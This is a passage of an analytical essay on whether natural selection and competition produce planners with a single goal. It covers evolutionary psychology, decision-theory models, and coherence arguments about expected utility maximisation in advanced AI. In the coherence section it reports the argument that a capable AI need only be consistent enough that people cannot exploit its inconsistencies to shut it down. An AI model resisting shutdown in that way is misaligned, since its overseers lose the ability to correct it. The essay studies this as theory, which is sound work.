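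The crows' failure on one task doesn't show that they never plan. Dennett also sets a much lower standard in some places, which an animal meets if it uses information to filter which new behaviours it tries. Fish would meet that standard. Godfrey-Smith thinks it is too generous, because an animal could meet it through simple associative learning, without assessing any consequences.

If offline testing really is rare, that may be because most animals do well enough without it, or because it is very useful but hard to evolve, since it needs some internal substitute for the results of acting. We can't tell which from how the ability is distributed today. Either way, its rarity would be evidence against the idea that natural selection, given a few hundred million years of changing environments, reliably turns animals into planners.

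### The price of representing a goal

In *The Evolution of Representational Decision Making*, Armin Schulz argues that representations can sometimes make decisions more efficient. A representation is an inner state that stands for something, such as the presence of a predator, regardless of how the animal detected it. Schulz accepts that using representations tends to be slower than reflex and to take more attention, but an animal that relies on reflexes may need a great many of them.

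An animal might see, smell or hear a predator, and its best escape might be different in each of four places. With reflexes alone, it would need 3 × 4 = 12 connections between what it senses and what it does. If all three signs lead to one inner state that represents "predator", it needs three connections into that state and four out of it, seven in total. An animal with only one way to escape would need three connections with reflexes alone and four with the inner state, so the inner state would be a waste.

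Representing a goal goes further, because the animal can compute a response without storing a table of responses, much as someone who can add doesn't need to memorise a table of sums. *The benefits of rule following* (2013) makes the same case for desires, and notes that the saving need not be adaptive. Schulz expects representations to be adaptive when the right response depends on many perceptual cues, when the animal can compute it fairly easily, and when the environment changes often. An ape deciding which coalition to join meets these conditions. Offers come in many forms and the group's membership changes, but the ape can take its time, and may only need to consider the size of the coalition and its own rank.

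Godfrey-Smith and Kim Sterelny argue instead that beliefs and desires evolved because they made behaviour more flexible in complex environments. *The adaptive importance of cognitive efficiency* objects that reflex-driven organisms can be just as flexible. In the discussion below Schulz's essay, the philosopher Shannon Spaulding asked whether some decisions are only possible for an organism that can represent its options. Schulz agreed that some are hard to make by reflex, especially those about causes. If A causes both B and C, an animal that represents this can immediately act on A to get B, and won't waste time on C. But Schulz thought a reflex-driven organism could imitate this if it learned fast enough.

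The disagreement is therefore smaller than it looks, because the value of foresight depends partly on how bad a failed attempt would be. An animal that loses only a minute by poking the wrong bush can learn by trial and error, but if the bush might contain a snake, it would do much better to work out the answer beforehand.

In *Efficient Cognition*, a review of Schulz's book, Zoe Drayson (2018) is not convinced by his comparison of the resources that reflexes and inference require. Schulz writes as though reflexive organisms store and consider their behavioural dispositions, but an ant doesn't look up its reflexes in a table. Its neural wiring uses energy, and it's unclear how to compare that with the resources needed to draw inferences. Drayson adds that an animal's body can reduce the computation it needs. A female cricket finds a chirping male without calculating his position, because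 the placement of her sense organs produces differences in sound that steer her towards him. Schulz has identified plausible conditions under which selection favours representation, but without a common measure of the resources involved, nobody can say how often real animals meet those conditions.

An animal can also represent the value of some options without having one goal for everything. David Spurrett (2018), in *The Descent of Preferences*, argues that inner rankings help an animal choose efficiently when its actions have many kinds of drawbacks and benefits. But he observes that no organism has a consistent ranking of all its options, though organisms should have one if ranking took no resources. Some conflicts have simpler solutions. A sea slug will eat almost anything, including its own eggs, but a hormone it releases while laying stops it from eating, so it doesn't need to compare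 the value of a meal with the value of its eggs.

Such fixed priorities also have a drawback. An animal that always put water before food would leave a large meal for a sip of water. Spurrett thinks that rankings could therefore help an animal decide when to switch between activities as well as what to do within one. But an animal might compare foods in detail while using some simpler mechanism to switch between feeding and fighting. That would be local optimisation, and on Spurrett's argument selection could favour it even if a complete ranking would require too many resources.

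### Why not evaluate everything?

A child who stubs her toe takes more care next time because it hurt, not because she estimated the effect on her future reproduction. DragonGod uses this example in *Consequentialism is in the Stars not Ourselves* to argue that it is impractical for a creature to judge every act by its long-run consequences. Most of that evaluation happens in advance, through selection, which leaves the creature with heuristics such as avoiding pain.

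Selection has several advantages over planning by an individual creature. The creature has to predict what its actions will lead to, and chaos limits how far ahead it can predict, however much computing power it has. Selection works from actual consequences, namely whether creatures leave descendants. It also draws on the experience of whole populations over many generations, whereas the creature may have half a second to decide. The best move can be computed in a simple game like noughts and crosses, but DragonGod thinks that computing the best action for a lifelong goal, at every moment and in a world as complicated as ours, would take more computation than physics allows.

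One commenter questioned whether evolution does more selection than individuals do. Selection is commonly measured in bits, and one bit halves the candidates, as when half of all children die before adulthood. The commenter estimated that evolution achieves 75 bits per generation on generous assumptions, and that a programmer who writes a thousand lines of code in a day achieves a thousand times as much. Another commenter replied that the quality of the test matters too, because evolution tests a whole organism in a complex environment, and nobody can select brain designs for intelligence at 75 bits a day.

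I think DragonGod's argument works well against the claim that creatures calculate the lifelong value of every act, but less well against the claim that they have a single goal. A chess player who has memorised twenty moves of an opening plays them without thinking, and saves her time for the middle game, but she is trying to win throughout. Similarly, a creature could rely on heuristics all day and still have a single goal, provided that it kept or dropped them according to how well they served that goal. Limited computing power restricts how often a creature can think about its goal, but to show that it has no such goal, one also has to show that it doesn't choose its heuristics in this way.

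The main reply to DragonGod is that heuristics fail in new situations. After discussing the essay with DragonGod, one commenter accepted that explicit thought is slow and that even a powerful AI would probably use heuristics for most decisions. But the commenter thought explicit thought would work best in novel situations, and stressed that it can also update the heuristics. This is the mixed design from the start of the section, with the added benefit that planning can create new habits. Suppose a novel situation comes up ten times in an animal's life. If the animal plans every time, it earns 80. If it plans once and then has a habit as good as an inherited one, it earns 8 the first time and 10 each of the other nine times, for a total of 98. So the ability to learn from planning makes planning more valuable, and also means the animal plans less often.

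More computing power could also favour planning, but perhaps by less than one might expect. Suppose that looking one step further ahead brings a benefit of 1 if the forecast is right, that a forecast n steps ahead is right with probability 0.8ⁿ, and that the computation for each step reduces the benefit by 0.3. Looking five steps ahead is then worthwhile, but a sixth step is not, because 0.8⁵ is 0.33 and 0.8⁶ is only 0.26. If computing becomes ten times more efficient, the horizon only triples, to fifteen steps, because forecasts become less reliable the further ahead they look. Better knowledge of the world would help more. If each step were 95% reliable, looking 23 steps ahead would be worthwhile even without more efficient computing.

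A related dispute is whether scarce computing power selects for long-term planners at all. Sceptics point to "novelty search", in which a program keeps whatever differs most from its earlier attempts, regardless of how close it is to an objective. This can beat programs that aim straight for the objective, because a step that looks like progress may lead to a dead end. Defenders of planning reply that the losing programs couldn't plan. A planner could see that exploring might help later, and would seek novelty as a means to its goal. The sceptics answer that this assumes the planner has enough computing power to work that out, and that successful organisms, from bacteria to people, are far from ideal planners. The defenders seem to be right about the novelty experiments, since comparing two kinds of search without foresight can't show that foresight loses. But they haven't shown that selection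 under tight limits on computing would produce foresight.

DragonGod also doubts that creatures with many values would turn themselves into single-goal planners if they could. Most people would presumably refuse a pill that made them care about only one thing, because it would destroy most of what they care about now. Critics reply that people who refuse the pill might still build a single-goal machine, and that anyone can always put a fixed-goal "wrapper" around a mind, even if this is inefficient. That may well be true, but selection would then have produced the planner's designer, not the planner itself.

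Selection should therefore tend to favour planning for problems that are new, that leave time to think, and where a failed attempt would do serious harm. Plans should extend about as far ahead as forecasts are useful enough to justify the effort of making them, perhaps a few seconds for a hunting animal or several decades for a person saving for a pension. But even a plan that lasts for decades needn't govern everything else the planner does. In the worked example, the mixed design scores 9.5 − 2p whether the animal plans for food on Monday and shelter on Tuesday or has one goal that covers both.

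## Why evolved creatures have many drives and not one goal of reproduction

Hardly anyone plans to have as many descendants as possible, even though people can plan decades ahead. If selection produced creatures whose only goal was reproduction, humans should be the best example, because they know where children come from and can figure out how to have more. Bostrom observes in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that the best way to have many offspring today would probably be to donate as much sperm or as many eggs as possible, and that most people have no great desire to do so.

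### Executing adaptations

Evolutionary psychologists explain this by saying that organisms execute adaptations rather than pursue fitness. The idea comes from *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* by John Tooby and Leda Cosmides (1992). An adaptation is a trait that spread because it helped an animal's ancestors or their relatives to reproduce. Selection builds an animal's inherited mechanisms over many generations, but it can't adjust how they respond to a particular situation. To explain why somebody salts her eggs, Tooby and Cosmides would ask what mechanism makes people like salt and how it worked when salt was hard to find, not how salting her eggs raises her fitness.

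The best-known example is our taste for sugar and fat, which led people to the scarcest and most valuable foods fifty thousand years ago. Calories are now so plentiful in rich countries that they do harm, but our taste buds haven't changed, and ice cream contains more sugar, fat and salt than anything our ancestors ate. Yudkowsky's essay *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* points out that nobody who was deliberately spreading their genes would eat a biscuit unless they were starving.

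Contraception separates sex from reproduction in the same way. Tooby and Cosmides (2005) note in *Conceptual Foundations of Evolutionary Psychology* that men pay prostitutes for sex they hope won't produce a child, while sperm banks have to pay men to donate. In many wealthy countries, the people who can afford more children choose to have fewer.

Unrelated children who grew up together in small groups on Israeli kibbutzim, which are communal settlements, later showed little sexual interest in one another. *The Past Explains the Present* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1990) attributes this to a mechanism that evolved to prevent incest. It responds to years spent together in early childhood, which reliably indicated kinship among hunter-gatherers. In the kibbutz, it put people off suitable partners. They presumably knew they weren't siblings, but knowing this didn't make them attracted to each other.

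Some researchers had instead treated behaviour as an attempt to maximise fitness in present conditions. Tooby and Cosmides reply that anyone determined to find a benefit in a behaviour can find one. In the kibbutz case, for example, someone could propose that strangers make better mates than childhood friends because they are easier to deceive.

An agent can follow built-in instructions and also have a goal. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay raised this objection with the example of the chess computer Deep Blue, which executes instructions but also maximises something. Deep Blue changes its move when the position changes, so that it still tends to win. A taste for sugar, however, stays the same when sugar stops helping people to reproduce, so by the definition of goal-directedness used so far, it is directed at sweet food and not at fitness.

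Tooby and Cosmides also make a stronger claim, that it is probably impossible to build a goal such as having as many offspring as possible into any computational system. Like DragonGod, they argue that the calculation would be too hard. But a person could decide to have as many descendants as possible, and would still have that goal even if they pursued it badly. So there must be some other reason why selection hasn't made this goal common.

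### Why liking food can work better than wanting descendants

The economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels (2006) argue in *Information, evolution and utility* that evolved creatures have many drives because they don't fully understand the causes and probabilities at work in their world. A creature with that understanding would do best if it valued only its expected number of descendants, but one that misjudges those causes and probabilities does better if it also values things such as food and sex.

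In their model, an animal has to accept or reject an option, such as a meal. Success means surviving long enough to reproduce. The chance of success is p if the animal eats and q if it doesn't. The animal can't be sure of either, but it gets imperfect signals of both and turns them into estimates. Call the true difference Δ = p − q, and the animal's estimate of the difference δ. Success is worth 1 to the animal, and eating is worth an additional y, whatever happens afterwards. The animal therefore eats when

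y + δ > 0

Selection can adjust y, which is how much the animal likes eating for its own sake. The best value satisfies

E(Δ | δ = −y) = 0

The left-hand side is the average true difference in cases where the animal is indifferent between eating and not eating. If eating would improve its chances in those cases, a slightly stronger liking for food would lead to better choices, and if eating would harm them, a slightly weaker liking would. Having no liking for food (y = 0) is best only if eating makes no difference on average in the cases where the animal thinks it makes none.

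In one of their examples, an animal that doesn't eat always has a one in three chance of success. The animal doesn't know this, and its guess is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Its chance if it eats is also equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, but it can observe that chance exactly. When the animal estimates that eating raises its chance by t, eating actually raises it by 1/6 + t/2 on average. This is zero when t = −1/3, so the best value of y, the strength of its liking for food, is 1/3. An animal with no liking for food succeeds 50% of the time, and one with the best liking succeeds 52.5% of the time. An animal that knew its true chance without eating would succeed 55.6% of the time, so the liking recovers a little under half of the success lost through ignorance.

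An animal's liking for food corrects its mistakes rather than measuring how valuable food is. If an animal likes sex and knows what leads to it, it doesn't need a separate liking for courtship, however important courtship is. An urge should be strongest where the animal's own judgement is least informative. People can avoid blinking for only a few seconds. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest this is because we are unlikely ever to have reliable information that not blinking is a good idea.

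Selection can change what an animal likes much more easily than it can give the animal better beliefs. If carrots are good for an animal, a mutation that makes it like carrots slightly more can spread, however complicated the reasons are. Inborn knowledge of vitamin A and all its effects would require far more mutations. As in Robson's model, the animal can't learn these effects by trial and error either, because one lifetime is too short. Similarly, nobody can calculate how winning an argument today will affect their number of grandchildren, but a person who enjoys being respected will seek status without that calculation.

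The result assumes that the animal interprets all its signals by the same rule, even when some are more reliable than others. Without this assumption, selection would only have to make the animal value success and reason correctly. Samuelson and Swinkels acknowledge that a single rule is unrealistic, but argue that any real brain must be crude compared with the range of situations it faces. Their conclusion doesn't require large or one-sided errors. In another of their examples, the animal estimates both chances correctly on average, and a built-in dislike of the option still improves its choices.

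Their model also explains why temptation depends on what is in view. An animal deciding whether to hunt may have good information about the dangers, because it can see predators or notice that game is scarce. An animal with a steak in front of it may think food is plentiful, but this is a poor guide to whether there will be a famine next year. A strong liking for steak would send the animal on hunts that are too dangerous, and a weak one would make it pass up steaks it ought to eat. It does better with a moderate liking for steak and a dislike of leaving one uneaten. Suppose, using invented numbers, that eating a steak has a value of 3 and walking away from one in plain view has a value of −2. Walking away then leaves the animal 5 worse off than eating, while not hunting leaves it only 3 worse off, so a danger it rates at 4 will keep it from hunting but not from eating.

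People with such preferences may order the steak and wish they had never entered the restaurant. No fixed ranking of meals describes their preferences, because how much they value a salad depends on whether a steak is nearby. So even when selection depends only on reproductive success, it can favour a creature whose preferences change with the options in front of it.

### Simulated rewards for water and open boxes

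Samuelson and Swinkels's animal makes one decision, whereas the simulated agents in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) learn throughout their lives. They use reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and gradually learns which actions lead to the most reward. Each agent experienced its reward but not its fitness, which only the researchers measured. The researchers searched for the built-in reward that led to the highest average fitness.

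In one experiment, an agent lived on a grid of 36 squares divided by barriers into four rooms. Food was in one corner and water in another, and the corners varied between simulated worlds. Each time the agent ate, it stopped being hungry for one step and gained one point of fitness. Drinking added no fitness, but the agent couldn't eat while thirsty, and after each drink it had a 10% chance per step of becoming thirsty again.

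The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The obvious choice, a positive reward for not being hungry and zero for everything else, did very badly. Many others beat even the best reward that depended on hunger alone. The best reward overall was as follows.

| State of the agent | Built-in reward |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | −0.01 |
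| Not hungry, thirsty | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry nearly all the time, so the first two rows matter most, and they amount to a penalty of 0.04 for being thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best hunger-only one penalized thirst, but the penalty had to be about the right size. With some other rewards, agents kept their thirst down far more of the time but had lower fitness because they didn't eat often enough.

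The other experiment replaced the food and water with two boxes. A closed box contained food, but the food escaped once the box was fully open, so the agent had to open a box and eat on the next step. In one version, there was no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best reward made hunger slightly less unpleasant when a box was half open. Agents with this reward learned to open boxes during the first half of their lives, even though it did not increase their fitness then, and an observer who saw only that half might have called it play. When food appeared, these agents immediately began eating at full speed, while agents whose reward depended only on eating still had to learn how to get the food.

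The advantage in both experiments comes from faster learning. The learning method that Singh and colleagues used eventually finds the best behaviour for any reward, so an agent that cared only about eating should also learn to drink if it lives long enough, but a dislike of thirst helps it learn this sooner. This fits Samuelson and Swinkels's result, since in both cases the additional values help a creature that doesn't yet understand its world. The simulations didn't include mutation or inheritance, however. The researchers tested every reward on a list, so they found which rewards selection would favour if they arose, but not whether they would arise.

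### One total or many separate values

Each of these agents still had one reward function and learned to maximise its total reward. The simulations are therefore evidence that the best built-in goal differs from fitness, but not that a creature should have several goals that it never adds together.

Francis Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that evolution gave animals many separate drives and never combined them into a single utility function. He builds on the psychologist Donald Campbell, who called drives and senses "vicarious selectors", meaning internal mechanisms that reject a bad action before it can kill the animal. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry that might poison it. More abstract selectors evolved later and worked alongside the older ones. An animal that feels pain can pull back from a thorn bush, and one that can imagine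 the pain can avoid the bush altogether. Heylighen holds that these selectors work on different problems and over different periods of time. He thinks that when they conflict in a human brain, something like a discussion resolves the conflict.

His main argument is that the sum would be impossible to calculate. Even someone buying an ordinary product cares about its price, safety, beauty, reliability and other things, and can't say whether safety matters two or three times as much as beauty. Because the factors also affect one another, the number of possible outcomes grows too fast for any physical computer to evaluate them all. This is a good argument against a complete and exact utility function, but a weaker one against a rough utility function, because a shopper who pays more for a safer car has somehow weighed safety against money. Robson and Robalino think neural activity provides something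 like a common scale, though the sea slug that can't eat while it lays eggs doesn't need one.

Heylighen concludes that language models have no inherited drive to survive or dominate, since users select them for being useful. He also argues that instrumental convergence can't happen, because no realistic utility function is computable. But an agent doesn't have to evaluate every possible outcome to notice that money would help it.

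There may not even be a single answer to what one person values. Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utility*, discuss findings that people routinely overestimate how much they will enjoy what they choose. They argue that selection may have produced this gap, because a creature whose enjoyment adjusts to its past experience can make better choices over time if the value guiding those choices is separate from its enjoyment.

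### How far human values are from fitness

Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book on the dangers of AI with Yudkowsky, thinks what humans value is very different from fitness. He asks people to imagine an offer to remove their enjoyment of beautiful scenery and replace it with a reasoning module that serves the same purposes better, such as finding safe places with plenty of food. Another adjustment would make up for any loss of attractiveness to mates. Someone who cared only about fitness would accept, but Soares wouldn't, and he expects most people wouldn't either. He also asks whether parents would stop loving their children if the children moved into computers and no longer had genomes.

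Soares accepts that people care a great deal about their children. He also accepts that probably no small change to human psychology would greatly increase fitness, since selection would already have made any such change. But loving a child is different from caring about the child's genes, and he expects the two to diverge further as people gain the power to change their circumstances.

DragonGod argues instead from the same facts that if mammals now value play and friendship for their own sake, then selection turned broadly useful things into final goals, and may do so fairly reliably. One reader of Soares's essay added that if humans ever settle the galaxy, they will have spread their genes far more successfully than any other animal, whatever their goals were.

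Humans can value many of the things that used to promote fitness without having fitness itself as a goal. Whether they want something as a means or for its own sake affects how they behave. Someone who wants status only as a means will give it up when it stops being useful, while someone who wants it for its own sake may pursue it even when this harms their health or family. Drives can also have limits that a general-purpose means doesn't. A hungry person stops wanting food after a large meal, even though more food might be useful later.

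### What further selection might produce

In a 2004 paper, Bostrom describes humans as being in "evolutionary disequilibrium" because their inherited dispositions no longer maximise their fitness in modern conditions. He thinks that if technology and society stayed as they are, humans would probably evolve preferences that fit those conditions better. They might come to want reproductive success directly, or develop a strong instinctive aversion to birth control. A culture that favoured large families might also spread before genes changed.

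Only the direct desire for reproductive success would come close to the single goal in the evolutionary claim. An aversion to birth control is just another drive, which a person could have alongside a love of music and a fear of heights. Selection does not generally favor the direct desire over such an aversion. Suppose that 1% of people have a trait that leads them to have three children for every two that others have, and that children always take after their parents. People with the trait will be in the majority after twelve generations, whether the trait is a wish for descendants, a horror of contraception or a fondness for babies.

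Bostrom's assumption of an unchanging environment favours the simpler drives, because the main advantage of an abstract goal is that it still works when circumstances change. If new contraceptives kept appearing, people with an aversion to pills might still use implants, whereas people who wanted as many descendants as possible would refuse both. Without such changes, the aversion would work just as well.

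Bostrom cites some evidence that selection is acting on human fertility. Studies from the early 2000s found that genes influence how many children people have. One, published in 2001, found that Roman Catholic women had about 20% higher reproductive fitness than women of other religions, and that university-educated women had 35% lower fitness than women with less than seven years of education. Research from 1953 found that the Hutterites, a religious group who oppose all birth control, averaged nine children per woman. These figures show differences in family size, but not a growing desire for descendants as such. The Hutterites, for example, have a different motive, because they regard a large family as a sign of God's blessing.

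The rest of Bostrom's paper is about a future in which people can "upload" their minds by having a computer run a detailed copy of their brain. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly, so their population might double within days. No economy could grow that fast for long, and average income would fall until most uploads could barely afford to keep running. Survival would then depend on small differences in efficiency.

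Bostrom describes two ways this could go badly. In "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the winners do nothing but repetitive work, and humour, love, art and play disappear because they no longer help anyone compete. In "The Mindless Outsourcers", uploaded minds start buying mental abilities they used to have themselves. Someone who can rent an arithmetic module has no reason to keep their own, and the same applies to language and eventually to decisions about how to run their life. Those who insist on doing their own thinking lose out to more efficient rivals. The result could be a rich and technologically advanced society in which nobody is conscious.

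Neither scenario requires the winners to have fitness as a goal, though Bostrom often calls them "fitness-maximizers". An upload that loved work, or was terrified of being idle, could win the first competition without any interest in copying itself. The outsourcing scenario suggests that competition can even break a single mind into a collection of traded parts, none of which needs a goal that covers everything the others do. Some unity might survive through the executive modules Bostrom mentions, which would manage a client's assets according to the client's goals. He also allows that the most efficient arrangement might be a bundle of abilities about the size of a human mind, but he sees no strong reason to expect this.

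Bostrom argues that once such competitors exist, those who still value play and friendship can't protect themselves by choosing to live differently. Even if they survived, they would control a shrinking share of the world's wealth. Banning new competitors wouldn't be enough, because some people alive today would gladly copy themselves and give up leisure if it increased their fitness. Society would have to change which traits succeed, for example by taxing outsourcing and subsidising minds that can enjoy their lives. Bostrom thinks only a singleton could do this reliably, since otherwise anyone who ignored the rules would gain an advantage. He describes one alternative, in which some of the less efficient agents join the winning side in a war and secure a permanent guarantee of safety, but he considers this costly and risky.

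He declines to predict any of this, and says there is no strong reason to think that unregulated evolution would or wouldn't lead to such outcomes. He wants to undermine confidence that evolution will keep producing things we value. A singleton would also end the kind of competition that the evolutionary claim relies on. Because it would have no rivals to outbreed it, its goals would depend on who set it up and how well it preserved them.

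## Whether competition eliminates inconsistent choosers

A creature with many drives can easily have inconsistent preferences, which can make it waste resources. Some writers on AI conclude that competition should remove such creatures and leave only agents that behave as though they were maximising a single utility function. If so, selection might eventually produce goal-directed agents, even if it starts with creatures driven by hunger, fear and a taste for sugar.

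The usual illustration is the money pump. Suppose an agent owns A but prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, and will pay $1 for any swap it likes. A trader offers it B for A, then C for B, then A for C. The agent accepts each swap and ends up with A again, $3 poorer. Its preferences haven't changed, so the trader can start again. If the agent had $30 to begin with, it would be broke after ten rounds.

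A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss for someone with inconsistent beliefs. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and a 60% chance that it will stay dry. She should be willing to pay 60 for a ticket worth 100 if it rains, and another 60 for a ticket worth 100 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so she loses 20 whatever the weather.

Agents that lose resources in these ways, whether animals, firms or computer programs, should do worse than rivals that don't. This is a reason to expect the survivors not to have circular preferences. The further claim that the survivors will be expected utility maximisers relies on a theorem from the 1940s.

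### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern studied preferences between gambles, counting a certain outcome as a gamble with only one result. They set out conditions, or axioms, that an agent's preferences might meet. In the usual modern version there are four:

- Completeness: given any two gambles, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
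- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it will give up Y for a gamble between X and Z when X is likely enough, and will keep Y when Z is likely enough.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a 30% chance of X to a 30% chance of Y when the other 70% leads to the same thing in both cases. The same goes for any other probability.

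The theorem is that an agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if they match those of an expected utility maximiser that assigns some number to each outcome.

We can find the numbers by giving the best outcome 1 and the worst 0. Suppose a woman's best holiday is the beach and her worst is staying at home. If she is indifferent between a guaranteed city break and a gamble with a 70% chance of the beach and a 30% chance of home, the city break is worth 0.7. Continuity ensures that such a probability exists, and independence ensures that the same numbers work for other gambles. For example, an even chance of the beach or the city is worth 0.85, so she should prefer it to an 80% chance of the beach and a 20% chance of home, which is worth 0.8.

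Many people violate independence. In the Allais paradox, they prefer a certain 1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of 5 million, an 89% chance of 1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But they prefer a 10% chance of 5 million to an 11% chance of 1 million. The second choice is the same as the first, except that an 89% chance of nothing replaces an 89% chance of 1 million in both options, so no set of numbers fits both preferences.

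Omohundro tried to derive the theorem's conclusion from the danger of losing resources. He argued that a system without a consistent utility function has vulnerabilities that will make it lose resources for nothing in return, so an advanced AI would come to maximise expected utility. Yudkowsky's Arbital essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* begins by asking why an AI should care that a formula is popular with academics. He answers that many different theorems point to the same formula. He argues that if we can't describe an agent as having consistent probabilities and utilities, it must be wasting some of what it values.

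Others then applied this to AI much more capable than people. They argued that such an AI could spot any mistake that people could, so it should look to us like an expected utility maximiser. Defenders of the argument add that the AI needn't be perfectly consistent, only consistent enough that people can't rely on its inconsistencies to shut it down.

### Shah: any behaviour maximises something

Rohin Shah objects that we learn very little from this conclusion, because even a rock maximises some utility function. The agent in the money pump does too. It might value having B in the morning, C at noon and A in the evening, and have paid 3 to get that sequence. Katja Grace of AI Impacts gives the similar example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline hasn't exploited her, because she wanted to visit Paris and then go home.

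The axioms put no limit on what an agent may care about, so they don't imply that it will care about the state of the world, let alone seek power over it. Shah also considers a world without chance, where an AI could predict everything exactly. Most of the axioms would be irrelevant there, and the theorem would require little more than a consistent ranking of outcomes. People who worry about AI would presumably still worry about it in that world, but it would be strange if they could deduce the danger just from the fact that an AI which prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z.

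One critic replies that evolution and AI training both select agents by their later results, so they would quickly eliminate anything that valued running in circles for its own sake. This seems right, but it adds the premise that the agent will care about outcomes. Shah accepts that there may be good arguments for this premise, such as that people will want to build AI that gets results, but he denies that it follows from consistency.

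### Thornley: gaps without losses

The philosopher Elliott Thornley rejects an earlier step in the argument. He examined the theorems that people usually cite and found none proving that agents must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if some available alternative is better in at least one way the agent cares about and worse in none. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't involve losses. Dutch books restrict an agent's beliefs but not its preferences. The "complete class theorem" does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

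The philosopher Johan Gustafsson also published a set of money pumps in 2022, aimed at each axiom. Thornley concentrates on completeness because Gustafsson's pumps for the other three axioms assume it.

Somebody might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her choose it. If she still has no preference, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and her preferences are incomplete. If she owns the egg, a trader might try to exploit this by offering to swap it for the album, and then to swap the album for the egg minus a dollar. She has no objection to either swap, but together they leave her a dollar worse off.

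She can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Once she has given up the egg, she won't accept the egg minus a dollar, so she keeps the album. Thornley shows that this rule never requires her to act against her preferences if she knows what offers are coming and plans ahead, because she would give up the egg only if something no worse would be available later.

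Gustafsson replies that she can no longer have the egg when the second offer comes, so it shouldn't affect her choice. Thornley answers that this may be a good point about what is rational, but the question is how an advanced AI would behave, and an AI that remembered what it had turned down would lose nothing. Other critics point out that each refusal makes her behave more like somebody with a complete ranking. Thornley agrees, but says she would have to refuse a wide range of offers before she behaved as if she had one, and that might never happen.

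The rule doesn't help an agent whose preferences go in a circle. In the money pump, an agent that holds C and is offered A has already turned down both A and B. The rule forbids taking A, which is worse than B, and also forbids keeping C, which is worse than A. Competition can therefore put agents with circular preferences at a disadvantage that agents with incomplete preferences can avoid. This matters for evolved creatures because, as Spurrett observed, no organism has a consistent ranking of all its options.

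### Bales: whether avoiding exploitation is worth it

Another philosopher, Adam Bales, asks whether an advanced AI would avoid exploitation at all. He notes that nobody has found a money pump that works against agents that violate continuity. Such an agent might pay a penny to avoid a 10% chance of some disaster, and also a penny to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance, or any smaller one. This isn't a guaranteed loss, though it may seem odd.

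Some outright inconsistent choosers can also survive competition. Suppose a company's board has three directors. Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each director can have a consistent ranking, but the board's majority preferences go in a circle. Companies in highly competitive markets still make decisions by vote. Bales infers that these circles rarely do much harm, or that the benefits of voting outweigh the harm.

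Consistency doesn't offer much protection either. An expected utility maximiser can still fall for a lie, give in to a threat or lose money to a trader who knows the market better. An agent might do better to put its effort into learning about markets than into making its preferences consistent. Calculating the expected utility of every option is also intractable unless the agent describes the world very coarsely.

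Bales adds a drawback that applies when an AI designs its own successor. If the AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, it might build a successor with a consistent ranking that puts A above C. That successor would pay to get A instead of C, even though the first AI prefers C to A.

Bales therefore expects pressure to be competent to push AI only somewhat closer to maximising expected utility, and mainly in situations that it often encounters and where somebody is likely to exploit it.

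### Grace's reply

Grace thinks there is still a real force towards goal-directed behaviour. She accepts Shah's point that any behaviour could be coherent, but replies that what matters is which behaviour is likely.

She asks readers to picture two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. Both cars look the same to an observer, but the second couple will probably settle their argument and drive off. An agent's preferences can conflict in the same way, and the conflict may lead it to change them even if an observer could invent a utility function that fits everything it has done so far.

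In another of Grace's examples, an assistant program buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that includes morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for a worse membership than the original $5 one, because it weighs quality against savings differently in different comparisons.

Grace describes three ways in which such losses could lead to change. The agent might reform itself, the people or selection process that produced it might make it more consistent, or more consistent agents might outcompete it. She expects a reformed agent to want roughly what it wanted before. If it used to value a red ball at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones, it will probably settle on a figure such as twelve, and it is unlikely to develop an unrelated desire. But she expects it to pursue its aims more effectively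 because it will waste less, like a company that stops changing its plans with each new chief executive.

This is a good reply to Shah, because a utility function that an observer made up doesn't resolve a conflict inside the agent. It works less well against Thornley, since an agent with gaps in its preferences may have nothing to fix. Greater consistency also doesn't mean fewer goals. An agent with a fixed exchange rate between red and blue balls still wants both, and a person could be perfectly consistent in trading off music, food and friendship without giving up any of them.

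Grace also accepts that the force doesn't obviously apply to creatures without anything like preferences, and that nobody knows how strong it is. Humans still make the inconsistent choices described by the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years. She warns against reading too much into this, because computers have quickly learned to do things that took humans that long, and because seeming inconsistent may sometimes help a social animal, as hypocrisy can.

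### How strong the pressure is

Whether selection favours consistency depends on how often inconsistency leads to a loss, how large the loss is, and how much it costs to be consistent. Suppose that an agent meets a money pump once in every 100 rounds of trading and loses 3 each time. Its average loss is 0.03 a round. If the mental machinery for keeping its preferences consistent costs 0.1 a round, selection favours the inconsistent agent, which is 0.07 a round better off. The machinery is worth having only if pumps turn up more than once in 30 rounds. (These numbers are invented, as are those in the next two paragraphs.)

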